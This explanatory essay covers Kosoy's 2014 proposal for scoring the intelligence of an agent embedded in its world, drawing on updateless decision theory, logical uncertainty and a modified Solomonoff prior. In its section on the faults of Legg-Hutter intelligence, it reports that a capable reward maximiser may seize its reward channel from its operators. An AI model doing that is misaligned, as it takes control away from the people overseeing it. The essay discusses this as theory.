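# Kosoy's "Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT" (2014)

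## The problem: scoring an agent that is part of its world

Vanessa Kosoy published *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* on 21 February 2014 under the name Squark on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The essay proposes a formula that gives a computer program a numerical score for intelligence when the machine running it is a physical part of the universe the program acts on. The best-known earlier formula placed the agent outside its world.

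Kosoy proposes an intelligence score that relies on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are still unproved. She first thought her method for doing this might be new, then recognised it as essentially that of another LessWrong author, Benja Fallenstein. She uses these probabilities to value each possible output of a decision procedure, following updateless decision theory (the "UDT" of the title). She then gets the score by applying this valuation to a range of possible universes, weighted by simplicity and by agreement with a rough initial guess about how the machine works. She also gives a variant that leaves the agent's preferences open.

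### Legg-Hutter intelligence

A score for general intelligence has to be a weighted average of an agent's performance over many possible worlds. The standard choice of weights is the Solomonoff prior. It applies to programs written as strings of bits for a fixed universal computer, which is one that can run any program. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. To predict a sequence, a reasoner discards every program that disagrees with the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

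Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the idea with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k fits it and gives 10 as the next term. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits it equally well but gives 58. The first rule gets more weight because it takes fewer bits to write down. The number of bits depends on the choice of universal computer, which is arbitrary. But switching to another computer lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines.

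Their intelligence score applies the same weights to environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a function that takes the history of actions, observations and rewards so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. An environment μ takes the history and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ.

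Suppose only two environments mattered, one with K = 3 and one with K = 5. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other scores 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. A specialist that earns nothing in the simpler environment and a perfect 1 in the other scores 1/32, or about 0.031. Legg and Hutter note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low for the same reason, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest.

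AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined some years before, has the highest possible score. At each step, it weights every environment by its prior and by how well the environment fits the history so far, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward over all possible futures. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K.

### The two faults

Kosoy first objects that the formalism is Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The agent π is a function with no location or physical memory, and its thinking uses no resources. The environment can affect it only by sending observations and rewards, so nothing that happens in the world can damage or rewrite it. In the standard example, an anvil falls on the machine running the agent, and the formula has no way to represent the computation stopping.

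Some versions of this complaint go too far, as Laurent Orseau, a theorist of artificial general intelligence, told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. If the environment includes the robot's body, with its sensors and motors, a Cartesian agent can predict that an anvil will crush the body and cut off all further reward. The framework fails when the environment can also affect the robot's brain. If the processor overheats or an intruder edits the source code, the agent may no longer compute what the theory assumes it computes.

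Naturalized induction is the problem of defining good inductive reasoning for an agent that is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent needs hypotheses about a universe that contains its own hardware. It also needs bridge rules, which link its data to physical states of the world, such as "this register reads 1 whenever the voltage at that transistor is high". The Legg-Hutter framework has a single bridge rule, which is that the agent receives whatever symbol the environment emits, and never revises it. A physical agent has to consider many candidate rules, including ones under which it stops receiving data. It also has to penalise complicated rules, because a sufficiently elaborate one can make almost any physics fit almost any data.

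The second fault concerns goals. Legg and Hutter define success as reward because they want a test for any system, including those too simple to understand instructions, much as people train animals with treats. But a capable agent that wants reward has a motive to take over the channel that delivers it. Kosoy expected a real system of this kind to take control of the reward signal from its operators, and she asked readers for the classic reference. One candidate was a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Orseau, which, in Muehlhauser's summary, showed that some kinds of advanced agent maximise reward by seizing control of their own inputs. The two faults also compound each other. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes that a reward maximiser may hijack its reward and, because it does not model itself, cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

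Kosoy wants to define goals over the contents of the universe. Replacing the reward with some other function of the agent's actions and observations is easy, but it does not achieve this. For example, a photograph could satisfy an agent whose goal is a camera image of a forest, but not one whose goal is the forest itself.

Kosoy's earlier post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013), listed three more problems with the Legg-Hutter score. The score does not account for how much computation an agent uses. For some trivial goals a very simple agent is optimal, so a high score need not indicate what we would call intelligence. And evolution produced intelligence with limited resources, which suggests that a limited amount of computation should be enough to measure it. Simulating the environments in the Legg-Hutter sum, however, would on average take an enormous amount.

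### Why decision theory comes in

A Cartesian score doesn't need decision theory, because the agent is a free variable. One can substitute any function for π and read off the reward without changing anything else in the formula. Once the agent is inside the world, its program is another fact about that world, with its own causes and with other facts that depend on it or correlate with it. To evaluate how good the world would be if the machine ran program Q, one must first settle which other facts to change as well, and decision theories disagree about which ones. Kosoy therefore treats a program's score as the value of a decision, the answer to "what should I program into my robot?" In the 2013 post she extends the idea to natural selection, which in a loose sense "decides" on human DNA.

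Newcomb's problem shows how the answers differ. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor predicted that the player would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The player may take the second box alone or take both.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box indicates an expected $990,000 and taking both indicates $11,000, so the evidential player takes one. Causal decision theory counts only the act's effects. The causal player takes both boxes because they are already full or empty, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that in causal theory the deciding agent is missing from its own model of the world, where its choice appears without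 a cause. Causal theory thus reproduces, at the moment of choice, the Cartesian separation Kosoy wants to remove.

Updateless decision theory comes from Wei Dai, who set out the basic question in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009): a decision algorithm with source code S and with all its memories and sensory data in a string X must choose an output string Y. The algorithm asks what would follow, logically, from its producing one output or another. A predictor that works by analysing the algorithm will have reached the same output, so the output "one box" goes with a full box. In the version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out as a formula, the algorithm evaluates whole policies before it looks at any input:

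EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f maps every possible input to an output, E ranges over possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of E assuming the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is the value of E. The algorithm first finds the best f, then applies it to the input it has received.

The order of these steps matters when both boxes are transparent. A player who can see the million learns nothing more from the choice, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. The updateless player compares policies in advance, finds that a policy of taking one box even when both are visibly full gets the box filled, and follows it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers this a mistake because taking both boxes guarantees an extra $1,000, though he grants that almost everyone who makes the mistake leaves with a million.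 His opponents answer that the rational pattern of behaviour is the one that serves the agent best. The dispute is unresolved for theories of rational choice, but a score for programs is closer to the opponents' view because it measures how well things go when a machine runs a given program.

### Orseau and Ring's embedded agent

Kosoy was not the first to put the agent inside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proceed in stages. They first limit the agent's computing time and memory. Then they move its code and memory into the environment, which can now alter both. In the last step the environment also does the computing, so no outside processor remains. The value they end up with is

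V(π_{<t}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) · [γ_t · u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})]

where π_t is the content at time t of the part of the world that counts as the agent, π_{<t} is the record of earlier contents, and π_{1:t} is that record extended to time t. The function ρ gives the environment's probabilities for what comes next, u assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to a history, and the weights γ_t, which add up to 1, fix how much each moment counts. The best agent is the initial string π_1, of at most a given number of bits, with the highest value.

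Orseau and Ring's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to detect and dodge those patterns. After the first step, the formula does not separate the agent from the rest of the grid. Orseau and Ring write that only processes such as the programmers who fix the initial string have genuine choice. Kosoy's question about the robot also starts with an agent that is part of its world.

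Kosoy objects that Orseau and Ring's framework is too general unless something constrains ρ. Orseau and Ring themselves show that when the environment can read the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent reward 0 and every other agent reward 1. No agent can therefore do as well as all others in every environment, so a score depends heavily on how ρ weights the environments. A related worry is that the framework loses the notion of an agent with inputs and outputs. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the real world is like that too, since a program that can copy itself onto many machines has no clear boundary. This is a fair defence of the framework as a description, but it does not supply the weights. In a footnote, Orseau and Ring suggest that ρ could be a universal prior biased by whatever people know about the world, but they don't specify the bias.

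### The 2013 attempt

Kosoy's first proposal, in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, starts with a tentative model of the universe that includes the machine, and a fixed learning time. In the simplest case, the model only rules out some changes of state, for instance any that break the machine's own rules of operation, and doesn't constrain what arrives at the machine's input register. She then conditions the Solomonoff prior over universes on the model having held throughout the learning time. After the learning time, the universe may depart from the model. The agent is a property q of the universe's state at the end of the learning time, such as the program then in the machine's memory, and U is the utility of the whole history.

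Her evidential score for a program Q is the expected value of U given that q = Q. The score is flawed because it rewards a program for being more likely to appear in good universes, even if the program does nothing to make them good. Suppose two universes are equally likely beforehand, a good one where U = 0.9 whatever the machine does and a bad one where U = 0.1 whatever it does. Program A turns up in the machine with probability 0.8 in the good universe and 0.2 in the bad one, and these probabilities are reversed for program B. Finding A in the machine makes the good universe 80 per cent likely, so A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. B scores 0.26, even though neither program has any effect on either universe.

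The causal score removes this error. Kosoy imagines a "divine intervention" that puts Q into the machine at the chosen moment, regardless of what happened before, and takes the expected value of U afterwards. Both programs in the example then score 0.5. But the causal score fails on Newcomb's problem. In her version, another agent, Ω, predicts what the machine will do and fills the boxes accordingly before the intervention. The intervention comes too late to change the contents, so the score favours a program that takes both boxes, even if that program knows about the prediction.

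Kosoy's updateless score is meant to keep the logical link between program and prediction while dropping the accidental correlations. It starts from a complete description of a universe, made up of the program for its physics and all the random numbers that settle its chance events. The first step is to find the estimate of U with the smallest expected squared error that any program can compute from this description within running time T. The second step is to find the best estimate by the same standard when programs are also given the information that q = Q. The difference between the two estimates is the gain from that information.

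The gain is greatest at an intermediate time T*, which is long enough to work out what follows from Q but too short to deduce Q from the physics. The gain vanishes if T is very large, because the first estimator then has time to deduce which program the machine contains, or if T is very small, because neither estimator has time to use its information.

Kosoy could not use the size of this gain as a score, because comparing it across different programs makes little sense. So she defined only maximal intelligence. A program Q is maximally intelligent if it is the best choice, judged with T* worth of computing, given that the universe is of the sort that gives rise to Q. She had no proof that any program meets this condition and no settled way to grade programs that fall short of it. By April 2013 she had turned to a variant of evidential decision theory, and in the 2014 post she called her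 earlier use of UDT unsatisfactory. She kept its central idea, which is to stop the reasoning after the consequences of a choice have become clear and before the choice itself has. But she replaced the time limit on estimators with a limit on how far one checks a set of mathematical statements for contradictions.

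## Probabilities for unproved statements, and the value of a decision

To stop reasoning partway, Kosoy needs probabilities for statements that the reasoning has not yet reached. Ordinary probability theory does not supply them, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and the laws of probability require anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of the digit too. Someone who has not calculated the digit cannot meet that standard. Uncertainty about an answer that mathematics settles but the reasoner has not worked out is called logical uncertainty.

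### Coins and contradictions

Kosoy's method, which she credits to Fallenstein, starts from a formal system F, meaning a precise language for mathematical statements together with axioms and rules of proof. A separate fair coin decides whether each statement in the language counts as true or false. At this point every statement has probability 1/2, even 1 + 1 = 3. The next step is to look for contradictions of length at most D, where D is a whole number that Kosoy calls the depth of analysis. If the assignment contains one, all the coins go back for another toss, and this continues until an assignment passes. The probability of a statement s is its chance of being true in an assignment that passes:

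P_D(s) = P_0(s | there is no contradiction of length at most D)

Here P_0 stands for the coins alone.

Some readers of *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* objected that the condition after the bar is not a statement of F, so P_0 gives it no probability. Kosoy answered that it is a condition on whole assignments of true and false to statements. Only finitely many statements are short enough to appear in a contradiction of length D, so an assignment has a positive chance of meeting the condition as long as F's axioms don't produce a contradiction that short. Statements longer than D keep their probability of 1/2. Kosoy therefore needs only one limit, while Fallenstein has two, one on which statements to include and one on how much to check.

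If three coin flips decide whether Y, "Y implies X" and X are true, there are eight possible assignments. If the only contradiction short enough to count comes from making Y and "Y implies X" true and X false, seven assignments survive. X is true in four of them, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 4/7. This rise comes from incomplete checking. A deeper check also discards assignments that make "Y implies X" false although Y is false or X is true. That leaves four assignments, with X true in two, so the probability of X returns to 1/2.

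*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* applies a closely related scheme to three statements, exactly one of which is true. As the reasoner proves piece by piece that exactly one is true, the probability of the first statement goes from 1/2 to 4/7, then to 2/5, 1/4 and finally 1/3. More checking can therefore move a probability away from its final value for a while. But once F can prove or refute a statement within the allowed depth, the statement's probability stays at 1 or 0 respectively.

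Kosoy remarks that D measures memory rather than time. Suppose the axioms include A₁ and 999 short implications, from A₁ to A₂, from A₂ to A₃ and so on up to A₁₀₀₀. An assignment that makes all the axioms true and A₁₀₀₀ false must, at some link, make a statement and the implication leading from it true but the next statement false. That link is a short contradiction. A depth large enough for the longest link therefore gives A₁₀₀₀ probability 1, however many links there are. A computer checking the chain would also need to hold only one link in memory at a time. Kosoy calls the memory "non-deterministic" because a contradiction only has to exist, and the definition does not require finding it. She suspected that the Curry-Howard isomorphism, a correspondence between proofs and programs, could make the remark precise, but said that she did not yet understand it.

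A modest depth can therefore be enough to settle the output of a program that runs for a very long time in little memory, though Kosoy does not draw this consequence. Each line in the record of such a run ("at step 5,000,000 the memory contains this") is short, and so is the inference from one line to the next. An output needs great depth only if the program uses a lot of memory.

### Expected values from binary digits

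A utility in this framework is a number between 0 and 1 that F defines. To estimate such a number X, Kosoy adds up its binary digits, each weighted by its probability of being 1:

E_D(X) = Σ_k 2^(−k) · P_D(the k-th binary digit of X is 1)

In binary, 3/4 is 0.11 and 1/8 is 0.001. If D is large enough to settle the digits that matter, the formula gives 1/2 + 1/4 for the first number and 1/8 for the second. If every digit has probability 1/2, the estimate is 1/2. If the first digit is certainly 1 and the rest remain at 1/2, the estimate is 3/4, halfway between the smallest and largest values X could still have. Digits beyond roughly the 2^D-th place always stay at 1/2, because naming the place takes more than D symbols, but they contribute almost nothing to the sum.

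A commenter asked why Kosoy did not use the usual formula for expected value, which sums each possible value x times the probability that X = x. She replied that when x is a long binary fraction, the statement "X = x" is longer than D and so has probability 1/2. Since there are infinitely many such fractions, the sum would grow without limit. Also, F may prove that X is not a finite binary fraction, as when X = 1/3.

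### The value of an output

Now let A be a decision algorithm, c one of its possible outputs, and U the utility. At depth D the value of c is

V_D(c, A; U) = E_D(U | "A produces c")

In other words, one keeps only the surviving assignments in which A produces c and estimates U from those. This works only while there are some left. If A does not in fact produce c, a deep enough check will usually refute the supposition, and its probability falls to zero. Kosoy therefore uses the last depth before that happens:

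D(c, A) = max {D : P_D("A produces c") > 0}

The value of c is defined as its value at depth D(c, A). If the supposition isn't refuted at any depth, as when A really produces c and F proves only truths, the value of c is the limit of its value at depth D as D grows. Kosoy calls the definition non-constructive because it assigns a value to each output without giving an algorithm for choosing an output.

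Newcomb's problem illustrates the definition. Let U be 3/4 if A takes only the second box and 1/8 if it takes both. The predictor works by analysing A, so A's output enters the definition of U twice, once as the prediction and once as the choice. The proof of what follows from "A takes one box" is short, because it only has to substitute that output in both places. Suppose depth 40 is enough for this proof and for the matching one about two boxes. Proving what A actually does is much harder and takes, say, depth 1,000, because A itself searches through proofs about the consequences of its outputs before it picks the best.

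At depth 20, neither consequence can be proved, and both outputs have values of about 1/2. From depth 40 to depth 999, taking one box is worth 3/4 and taking both is worth 1/8. If A takes one box, a proof at depth 1,000 refutes "A takes both boxes", so the value of taking both comes from depth 999 and is 1/8. The supposition that A takes one box is never refuted, and its value stays at 3/4. If A were badly designed and took both boxes, the values would still be 3/4 and 1/8, so A would have made the worse choice by those values. Kosoy gave the same argument in the comments for any algorithm of this type with two outputs worth u₀ and u₁. She added that if these numbers have long binary expansions, the values are only approximate, and their precision depends on the depth at which A's own output becomes provable.

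One commenter was nearly right that the details of P_D hardly matter and that any probability distribution over logical statements would do. However, the distribution does need something like D, which can be raised step by step until a supposition fails.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It chooses by looking for proofs about what it would gain from each action. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gains nothing" is true. The agent might find a proof of that statement early in its search, take the $5 because of it, and thereby make the statement true. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, allows a proof to support itself in this way. The proof is valid, but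 it doesn't help the agent choose well. The example involves no inconsistency, although a commenter doubted that the problem could affect an agent that reasons in a consistent system.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) distinguishes "natural" proofs about an action from "spurious" ones. A natural proof traces the action's consequences. A spurious proof first simulates the agent, shows that it does not take the action, and then uses that fact to derive any absurdity.

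Stopping early is meant to keep the natural proofs and exclude the spurious ones. Kosoy does not explain why this should work, but the reason seems to be as follows. Suppose that, at some depth of the check, taking the $10 yields $10 in every surviving assignment. A spurious proof that it yields nothing would contradict this, so once the check is deep enough to include that proof too, no assignment in which the agent takes the $10 can survive. Taking the $10 then has probability zero, but the valuation has already stopped at a smaller depth. The natural consequence therefore determines the value, provided that its proof comes within reach first.

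The method fails when A's output is easier to settle than its consequences. Suppose a one-line program always outputs "left", which is worth 1/4, and "right" would be worth 1/8, but proving the value of "right" takes depth 500. A depth of 10 might be enough to refute "the program outputs right". The valuation of "right" then stops before the check reaches any digits of U, and if no short contradiction happens to bear on them, the result is about 1/2. The definition therefore ranks "right" above "left" even though "right" is worse. This example is not Kosoy's, but it follows from her definition. Because D measures memory, the same problem could affect a program that deliberates for years but uses little memory. One commenter accepted that the rule was aimed at the 5-and-10 problem but suspected that it might introduce other problems.

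As a different safeguard, Fallenstein's own decision algorithm immediately carries out any available plan that its probabilities rule out. A sound system can therefore never rule out a plan, so every plan keeps a positive probability. Kosoy cannot use this safeguard because the score must apply to programs that contain no such rule.

### Does P_D converge?

For statements that F can neither prove nor refute, Kosoy did not know whether P_D converges as D grows. She did not expect it always to converge to 0 or 1, because that would seem to get around Gödel's theorem that consistent systems of this strength leave some statements undecided.

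Her main critic on this point was probably Abram Demski. The critic compares Fallenstein's distribution with "my prior" and mentions attending the MIRI workshop where the mathematician Will Sawin proved a related theorem. Demski wrote up that theorem with Sawin and, according to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, had proposed a prior over logical statements in 2012. The critic suspected that P_D does not converge. At any stage, infinitely many statements Y have not yet appeared in a contradiction. For each of them, the check will eventually discard the assignments in which Y and "Y implies X" are true and X is false. If X is an undecided statement with probability 1/2, this raises its probability to 4/7, as in the three-coin example. Other contradictions may bring X back to 1/2, but another Y will always push it away again, and the pushes never get smaller. Ten such pushes with nothing to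 offset them would raise the probability of X to about 0.95.

The reply in the thread was to let X be a new symbol that appears in no axiom. Every consistent assignment that makes X true then has a matching one that makes it false. The critic agreed about the symmetry and thought it counted against convergence, because an earlier version of the argument had implied that any limit must be 0 or 1. Kosoy answered that the symmetry holds at least approximately at each depth, not only in the limit, so the probability of X should converge to 1/2.

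Counting the possible truth assignments, which neither side did, supports Kosoy. The contradiction between Y, "Y implies not X" and X contains the same symbols as the contradiction between Y, "Y implies X" and not X, so a check by length should discard both at the same depth. If coin flips decide the truth of Y, X and both implications, there are 16 assignments. Removing those that contain either contradiction leaves 12, and X is true in six of them. The critic had assumed for convenience that contradictions disappear one at a time, but in Kosoy's scheme they disappear in batches. This answers the critic's argument only when the symbols have no content. Where the axioms treat X and its negation differently, the effects on X's probability may not cancel.

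Participants at the workshop described in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* met a similar difficulty when they tried to build up theories one axiom at a time while checking only for short contradictions. Sometimes neither an axiom nor its negation would pass the check. They could have fixed this by adjusting earlier probabilities, but feared that the probabilities would then oscillate, and dropped the idea. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* later argued that, for a broad class of probability assignments, someone who chooses which implications to prove can push the probability of a statement as high or low as they like. *An Untrollable Mathematician* then described a prior that resists this and whose probabilities converge whatever the order of the proofs.

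A commenter on Kosoy's post also offered a construction designed to converge. It lists the statements in order of length and tosses a coin for each in turn. When it finds a contradiction, it reverses the choice for the latest statement involved and searches again. Earlier choices gradually become fixed, so the probability that each statement ends up in the final set has a limit.

Sawin's theorem limits even a convergent distribution. A Π1 statement says that every number passes some test that a computer can complete, as in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 statement says that for every number there is another that stands in some checkable relation to it, as in the conjecture that there is always a further pair of twin primes beyond any number. Kosoy guessed that if F can prove each instance of a Π1 statement, the probability of the whole statement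 should tend to 1 even if F cannot prove it. The critic replied that a convergent distribution with this property must tend to 0 on some true Π2 statements, and doubted that P_D has the property. Kosoy asked whether the result had appeared anywhere. MIRI released Sawin and Demski's write-up that December. Its abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2014), words the conclusion slightly differently. Given some plausible coherence conditions, certainty about true Π1 statements forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 statements.

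Kosoy's answer to the debate was that convergence does not matter as long as the utility function is computable. A finite computation then settles each digit of U, so the probability of that digit reaches 0 or 1 at some finite depth. This is a good answer for the output that A actually produces, whose value is a limit. The valuation of any other output stops at a finite depth, so it involves no limit, but computability does not ensure that the digits are settled by that depth.

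### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues later gave a far stronger account of logical uncertainty. They treat the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Their criterion is that no trading strategy that can be generated in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. They found a computable algorithm that meets this criterion, which makes it a logical inductor, and proved that its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns patterns long before it can prove them. For instance, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to each claim that a particular one is a 7. P_D has no comparable way of learning from how often similar statements have turned out true. Sawin's theorem is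 also not a problem for a logical inductor, which never becomes completely certain of a statement it cannot prove.

However, the guarantees are mostly about the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and is of theoretical rather than practical interest. It also does not seem to supply the suppositions that Kosoy needs. One can use its prices to calculate an expected utility conditional on A producing c. But if A never produces c, every bet on that condition is called off, so no trader can profit from an absurd estimate and the criterion does not require the algorithm to correct it. *Open problem*, an essay on "thin" logical priors, describes as unsolved the problem of defining a computable prior over logical facts that assigns reasonable probabilities to what would follow from actions an agent does not take.

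## The prior and the intelligence score

Kosoy's valuation of a decision applies to one algorithm and one utility, both of which F defines completely. Someone about to program a robot doesn't know what kind of universe the robot will run in. The score therefore has to be a weighted average over many candidate universes.

### The innate model

The innate model N is a rough description of the universe, including the machine that runs the agent. It represents the universe as a sequence of natural numbers Y = (y₀, y₁, y₂, …), where each number encodes the state of the world at one moment. N restricts which sequences can occur. It may contain exact laws, probabilistic laws or only a few constraints, and it may leave the starting state open.

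In Kosoy's simplest example, N describes a universal Turing machine (a basic computer with a tape for memory) with some added "sensory" registers. The machine must obey its rules from one step to the next, but anything may appear in the registers. A richer N could add a model of the machine's surroundings. N could also be a cellular automaton in which certain cells together count as the agent.

Kosoy includes N because nobody can program a machine without at least a guess about how it works. A string of bits that is a good program for one processor is gibberish for another, and most computable universes contain neither processor. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, similarly doubt that Orseau and Ring's framework is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

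N also supplies the terms for stating goals. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a MIRI report, Soares (2015) considers an agent scored by how much diamond it creates. Computing the score requires counting carbon atoms bonded to four others, but the model of the world is a Turing machine with no part labelled "atom". Kosoy avoids this problem by writing Y in N's terms from the start. If N describes atoms, every hypothesis has to produce a history of atoms, so the utility function can count them.

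Soares also complains that Orseau and Ring require people to supply a probability distribution that already contains their beliefs about the environment. Kosoy requires only N and a number for how much to trust it.

### The quasi-Solomonoff measure

An agent with complete confidence in N would have no need of induction. Kosoy therefore introduces τ, the timescale over which she expects N to hold, and gives each hypothesis H the weight

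QS(H) = 2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/τ))

A hypothesis is a program that computes each state of the universe from the earlier ones. L(H) is its length in bits, and t(H) is the number of steps for which it remains compatible with N. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities. The first factor in each weight is the Solomonoff prior. The second is 0 for a hypothesis that contradicts N from the start, roughly t(H)/τ for one that first contradicts N long before τ, and 1 for one that never contradicts it. Kosoy defines t(H) only for an N made of exact laws or constraints, though she thinks the definition extends to probabilistic ones.

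Suppose that a 10-bit hypothesis breaks N after one step and a 20-bit hypothesis never does. By length alone, the 10-bit hypothesis has 1,024 times the weight of the other. At τ = 1,000, its early break reduces its weight about a thousandfold, so the two are roughly equal. At τ = 1,000,000, the 20-bit hypothesis has about 977 times the weight of the 10-bit one.

In the 2013 version, N had to hold throughout a fixed learning time. A hypothesis kept its full weight if it met this condition and was dropped if it broke N even one step too soon. The new formula amounts to making the learning time random. If the learning time follows an exponential distribution with mean τ, the chance that it ends before H breaks N is exactly 1 − e^(−t(H)/τ).

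In the comments on *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy argued that the choice of universal computer also matters less with this kind of prior, because a detailed model selects long hypotheses, which are less sensitive to that choice. This is only partly right. The translator between two computers is short relative to long hypotheses, but ten extra bits still divide a hypothesis's weight by 1,024, regardless of its length.

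### The score

The score needs two more functions. The decoding Q takes a history and returns the agent's program, for instance the one loaded into the machine at time 0. The utility U gives each history a value between 0 and 1. The score of a program Q₀ is then

I(Q₀) = E_QS[E_max(U(Y(H)) | "Q(Y(H)) = Q₀")]

where Y(H) is the history that H produces. In words: pick a hypothesis at random according to the QS weights. Suppose that the program in its machine is Q₀. Estimate the utility of the history under that supposition, at the greatest depth of analysis that does not refute it. Then average these estimates over all hypotheses.

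A commenter could not see how the result depends on Q₀. Kosoy replied that the dependence comes entirely from the supposition inside the inner estimate, since the QS weights are the same for every program. The decision algorithm A is replaced by H, the whole process that determines which program is in the machine, and the "decision" is the choice of program. Updateless decision theory usually assumes that the algorithm is known, but here it is uncertain. Kosoy considers this realistic because real decision-makers don't know their own algorithms.

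Plain conditioning, as in the evidential score of 2013, would instead keep only the hypotheses in which Q₀ actually ends up in the machine. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, one worth 0.9 and the other 0.1. Program a arises in the first and adds nothing. Program b arises in the second and adds 0.05 wherever it runs. Conditioning gives a score of 0.9 to a and 0.15 to b, so the useless program ranks higher. Kosoy's formula scores each program as if it ran in both universes and averages the results. Program a gets the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5, and program b gets the average of 0.95 and 0.15, which is 0.55.

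Wyeth and Hutter found the same evidential pattern when they embedded AIXI in the most direct way, by using a single universal prior to predict its actions as well as its observations and rewards. Each action then shifts weight toward worlds in which that action was likely. The prior can also fail to learn a trivial world in which each reward copies the preceding action. The probability it assigns to the next reward being a copy does not converge to 100 per cent for some uncomputable sequences of actions.

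Kosoy's earlier causal score would also give 0.5 and 0.55 in the two-universe example. It differs from the new score when something in the universe predicts the program, as in Newcomb's problem.

The valuation still fails when an output is easier to settle than its consequences, which may often happen with a simple N. If H produces the machine's initial tape by a short calculation, a fairly shallow check rules out every other program, and the estimates for those programs stay near 1/2 however good the programs are. Kosoy does not discuss this case. The problem would be smaller if N were detailed enough to include the programmer, whose deliberations would be harder to settle. Kosoy mentions such an N as the most literal reading of the score, but expects a simple N to be more convenient for theory. A simple N also separates an agent's intelligence from the details of its creator.

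### A critical timescale

If τ is too small, an agent cannot rely on its own memory or reasoning, so it cannot deduce anything. If τ is large, it can use what it knows to learn more. Kosoy conjectures that this feedback becomes possible at a critical value τ*, and that I(Q) is not smooth there, much as the properties of water change abruptly at its freezing point. She suggests setting τ to τ* because updateless decision theory calls for as little updating as possible, and trusting N is a kind of update.

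As stated, the conjecture fails for any single program. If we group the hypotheses by the number of steps n for which they agree with N, the score depends on the timescale τ only through the factors 1 − zⁿ, where z = e^(−1/τ). The score is therefore a ratio of two power series in z whose coefficients have finite sums, and such a ratio is smooth at every finite τ.

The best score that any program achieves can still have a kink as τ increases, because a different program can become the best. With only the 10-bit and 20-bit hypotheses from before, a cautious program scores 0.5 under either, while a program that relies on N scores 0.9 if N holds and 0.3 if it breaks. The cautious program scores higher overall until τ reaches about 512, when the 20-bit hypothesis has a third of the total weight. Above that, the other program scores higher. Kosoy suspected that learning reinforces itself above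 some such point, but this remains an open question.

### Counting hypotheses and bridge rules

One commenter on *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* asked how an agent could ever show that a very simple hypothesis, Y = 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, is wrong. If the numbering is arranged so that the hypothesis agrees with N at the first step, t(H) is 1 and the hypothesis keeps some weight forever. Kosoy answered that an agent can eliminate short hypotheses as it gathers data, and that a sufficiently large τ suppresses every hypothesis that breaks N early. The commenter had at first mistaken QS, which is a prior, for the agent's beliefs after seeing the data.

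However, a "sufficiently large" τ may have to be enormous. Breaking N after one step divides a hypothesis's weight by about τ. If the counting hypothesis takes 10 bits and the shortest hypothesis that respects N takes 300, the longer one weighs more only when τ exceeds 2^290, or about 2 × 10^87 steps. That seems unrealistic as an estimate of how long N will hold.

Still, the counting hypothesis would be less of a problem for a score than for a forecast. No program can affect the sequence, so the hypothesis should add about the same amount to every program's score. If it had 99 per cent of the weight and gave every program 1/2, the scores of 0.5 and 0.55 in the earlier example would become 0.5 and 0.5005, which are closer together but in the same order.

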